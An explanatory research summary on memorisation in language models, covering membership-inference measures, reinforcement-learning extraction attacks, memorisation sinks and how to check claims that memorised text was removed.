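### Membership signals in representations and readout

*From Representation to Readout* (Dai, Hu et al., 2026) distinguishes two reasons membership inference can succeed. The model's internal states may contain more information about its training text, or the output layer may make better use of information that was already there.

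They measure these with two scores at each layer. Both start from the loss of a simple baseline that knows only how common each token is:

$$D=\mathcal{L}_{\text{baseline}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}\qquad U=\mathcal{L}_{\text{baseline}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{output layer}}$$

$D$ measures how well a linear probe can predict the correct next token from the internal state. $U$ measures how well the model's own output layer does when applied directly to that state. The researchers calculate how much each score changes during training for examples in the training data, then subtract the change for comparable examples that were not. If $U$ rises by 0.3 for training examples and by 0.1 for the others, the membership effect is 0.2.

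The researchers trained a language model on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning produced membership effects in both scores, and these grew with more epochs. The researchers then tested attacks that use reinforcement learning to make a model reconstruct its training text. The attacks produced a membership effect of about 0.2 in $U$ at the final layer, while the effect on $D$ stayed close to zero. They lowered $U$ for all the examples, but less for those in the training data, so they did not strengthen the output for training examples.

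In a separate experiment, a model was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers and never used the written solutions. The table shows how well the model's loss on those solutions identified the training problems. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| Training | Membership inference score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.491 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, one epoch | 0.661 |
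| Supervised fine-tuning, two epochs | 0.908 |
| Reinforcement learning, equivalent to one epoch | 0.493 |
| Reinforcement learning, equivalent to two epochs | 0.494 |

Reinforcement learning left almost no membership signal in the loss, so a loss-based test would have missed its effect on the model's answers. Accuracy on the training problems rose from 14.1% to 17.0%, while accuracy on comparable problems fell from 13.2% to 8.8%. The evidence is fairly weak, because each group had only 64 problems and the 95% confidence interval for the final gap runs from 0.8 to 15.9 percentage points.

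The distinction between representation and readout also depends on the probe. A linear probe gives only a lower bound on the information in an internal state, so a membership effect near zero in $D$ does not prove that the information stayed the same. In one of the two datasets, the attack produced a small but significant effect on $D$ at layer 8.

### Entangled memories and memorisation sinks

Removing memorised text from a trained model is difficult if the model recites it using the same mechanisms it uses to write anything else, because disabling them would damage ordinary writing too. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) argues that verbatim memorisation is entangled with general language modelling in this way. Mislabelled images conflict with the patterns a classifier learns from other images, but the passages language models recite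 are usually neither rare nor noisy. A model can use grammar and common phrases to produce much of a memorised news report, and may need to memorise only the names and numbers.

*Memorization Sinks* (2025) tries to prevent this problem by changing how the model trains. Like example-tied dropout for image classifiers, the method reserves some neurons for memorisation. Each training sequence has an ID that determines which of these neurons are active when the model trains on it. Repetitions of a sequence therefore train the same reserved neurons, which most other sequences don't activate. This protects the stored text from being overwritten, and the developer can disable the reserved neurons after training.

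The researchers tested the method on small models trained on simple stories. The loss on repeated sequences stayed comparatively high across a range of model sizes, whereas a normally trained model reached nearly zero loss on them. The method worked less well when many of the IDs differed between repetitions, and it failed when each sequence activated too large a share of the reserved neurons.

The need for consistent IDs could be a problem with natural text. Two versions of a press release that differ by one word would have to share an ID, so the developer must decide in advance what counts as a near-duplicate. Otherwise, each version would train different reserved neurons, and only the shared neurons would be trained on both.

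These two studies are compatible, because one examines models after ordinary training and the other changes the training itself. The sink experiments suggest that developers can avoid at least some entanglement, though they are not yet strong evidence about large models trained on varied text. If the separation is complete, the loss on the memorised sequences after disabling the reserved neurons should be about the same as in a model that never trained on them, so a high loss alone is not enough to show it.

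### Checking a claim of removal

If a model stops reciting a passage after an edit, the edit may have erased the passage, hidden it or damaged the model in general. Researchers should therefore test memorised text that they did not use to design the edit. A developer who removes one person's records should leave this other text intact, but one who claims to have reduced memorisation in general needs to show that the model has more difficulty reciting it. The test passages should have similar lengths, since a model is more likely to keep reciting short ones after any disruption.

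Counting near-copies and varying the prompt can reveal memorised text that an exact-match test misses. After the curvature edit, the model completed 16.1% of the quotations exactly but 23.8% with a near match. Merullo and colleagues also used a test from Huang and colleagues that varies the position of the prompt. This increased the average length of exact matches from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They consider their edit more robust than two older methods, for which matches grew by 16 and 13 tokens. But the relative increase was larger for their edit, with matches doubling in length, compared with increases of 84% and 57% for the older methods.

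A test of general ability should cover a range of specific skills as well as perplexity, because perplexity doesn't show which skills an edit damaged. The curvature edit raised perplexity by 20%, but the model lost up to a third of its accuracy in mathematics and kept nearly all its logical reasoning. Rare languages and uncommon facts are especially worth testing after an edit that removes rarely used components.

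Finally, the result should hold under a second measure of memorisation, because an edit can stop greedy decoding from reproducing a passage by changing a single output token. Comparing the passage's probability with that of similar unseen text would reveal any memorisation that the greedy test missed.

Measuring probability can also miss effects of training, as in the reinforcement-learning experiment by Dai and colleagues, so it helps to test the model's answers. Relearning tests can then show whether the removed text returns unusually quickly. Merullo and colleagues expect that memorised data could resurface after further training and do not claim that their edit removes it completely.
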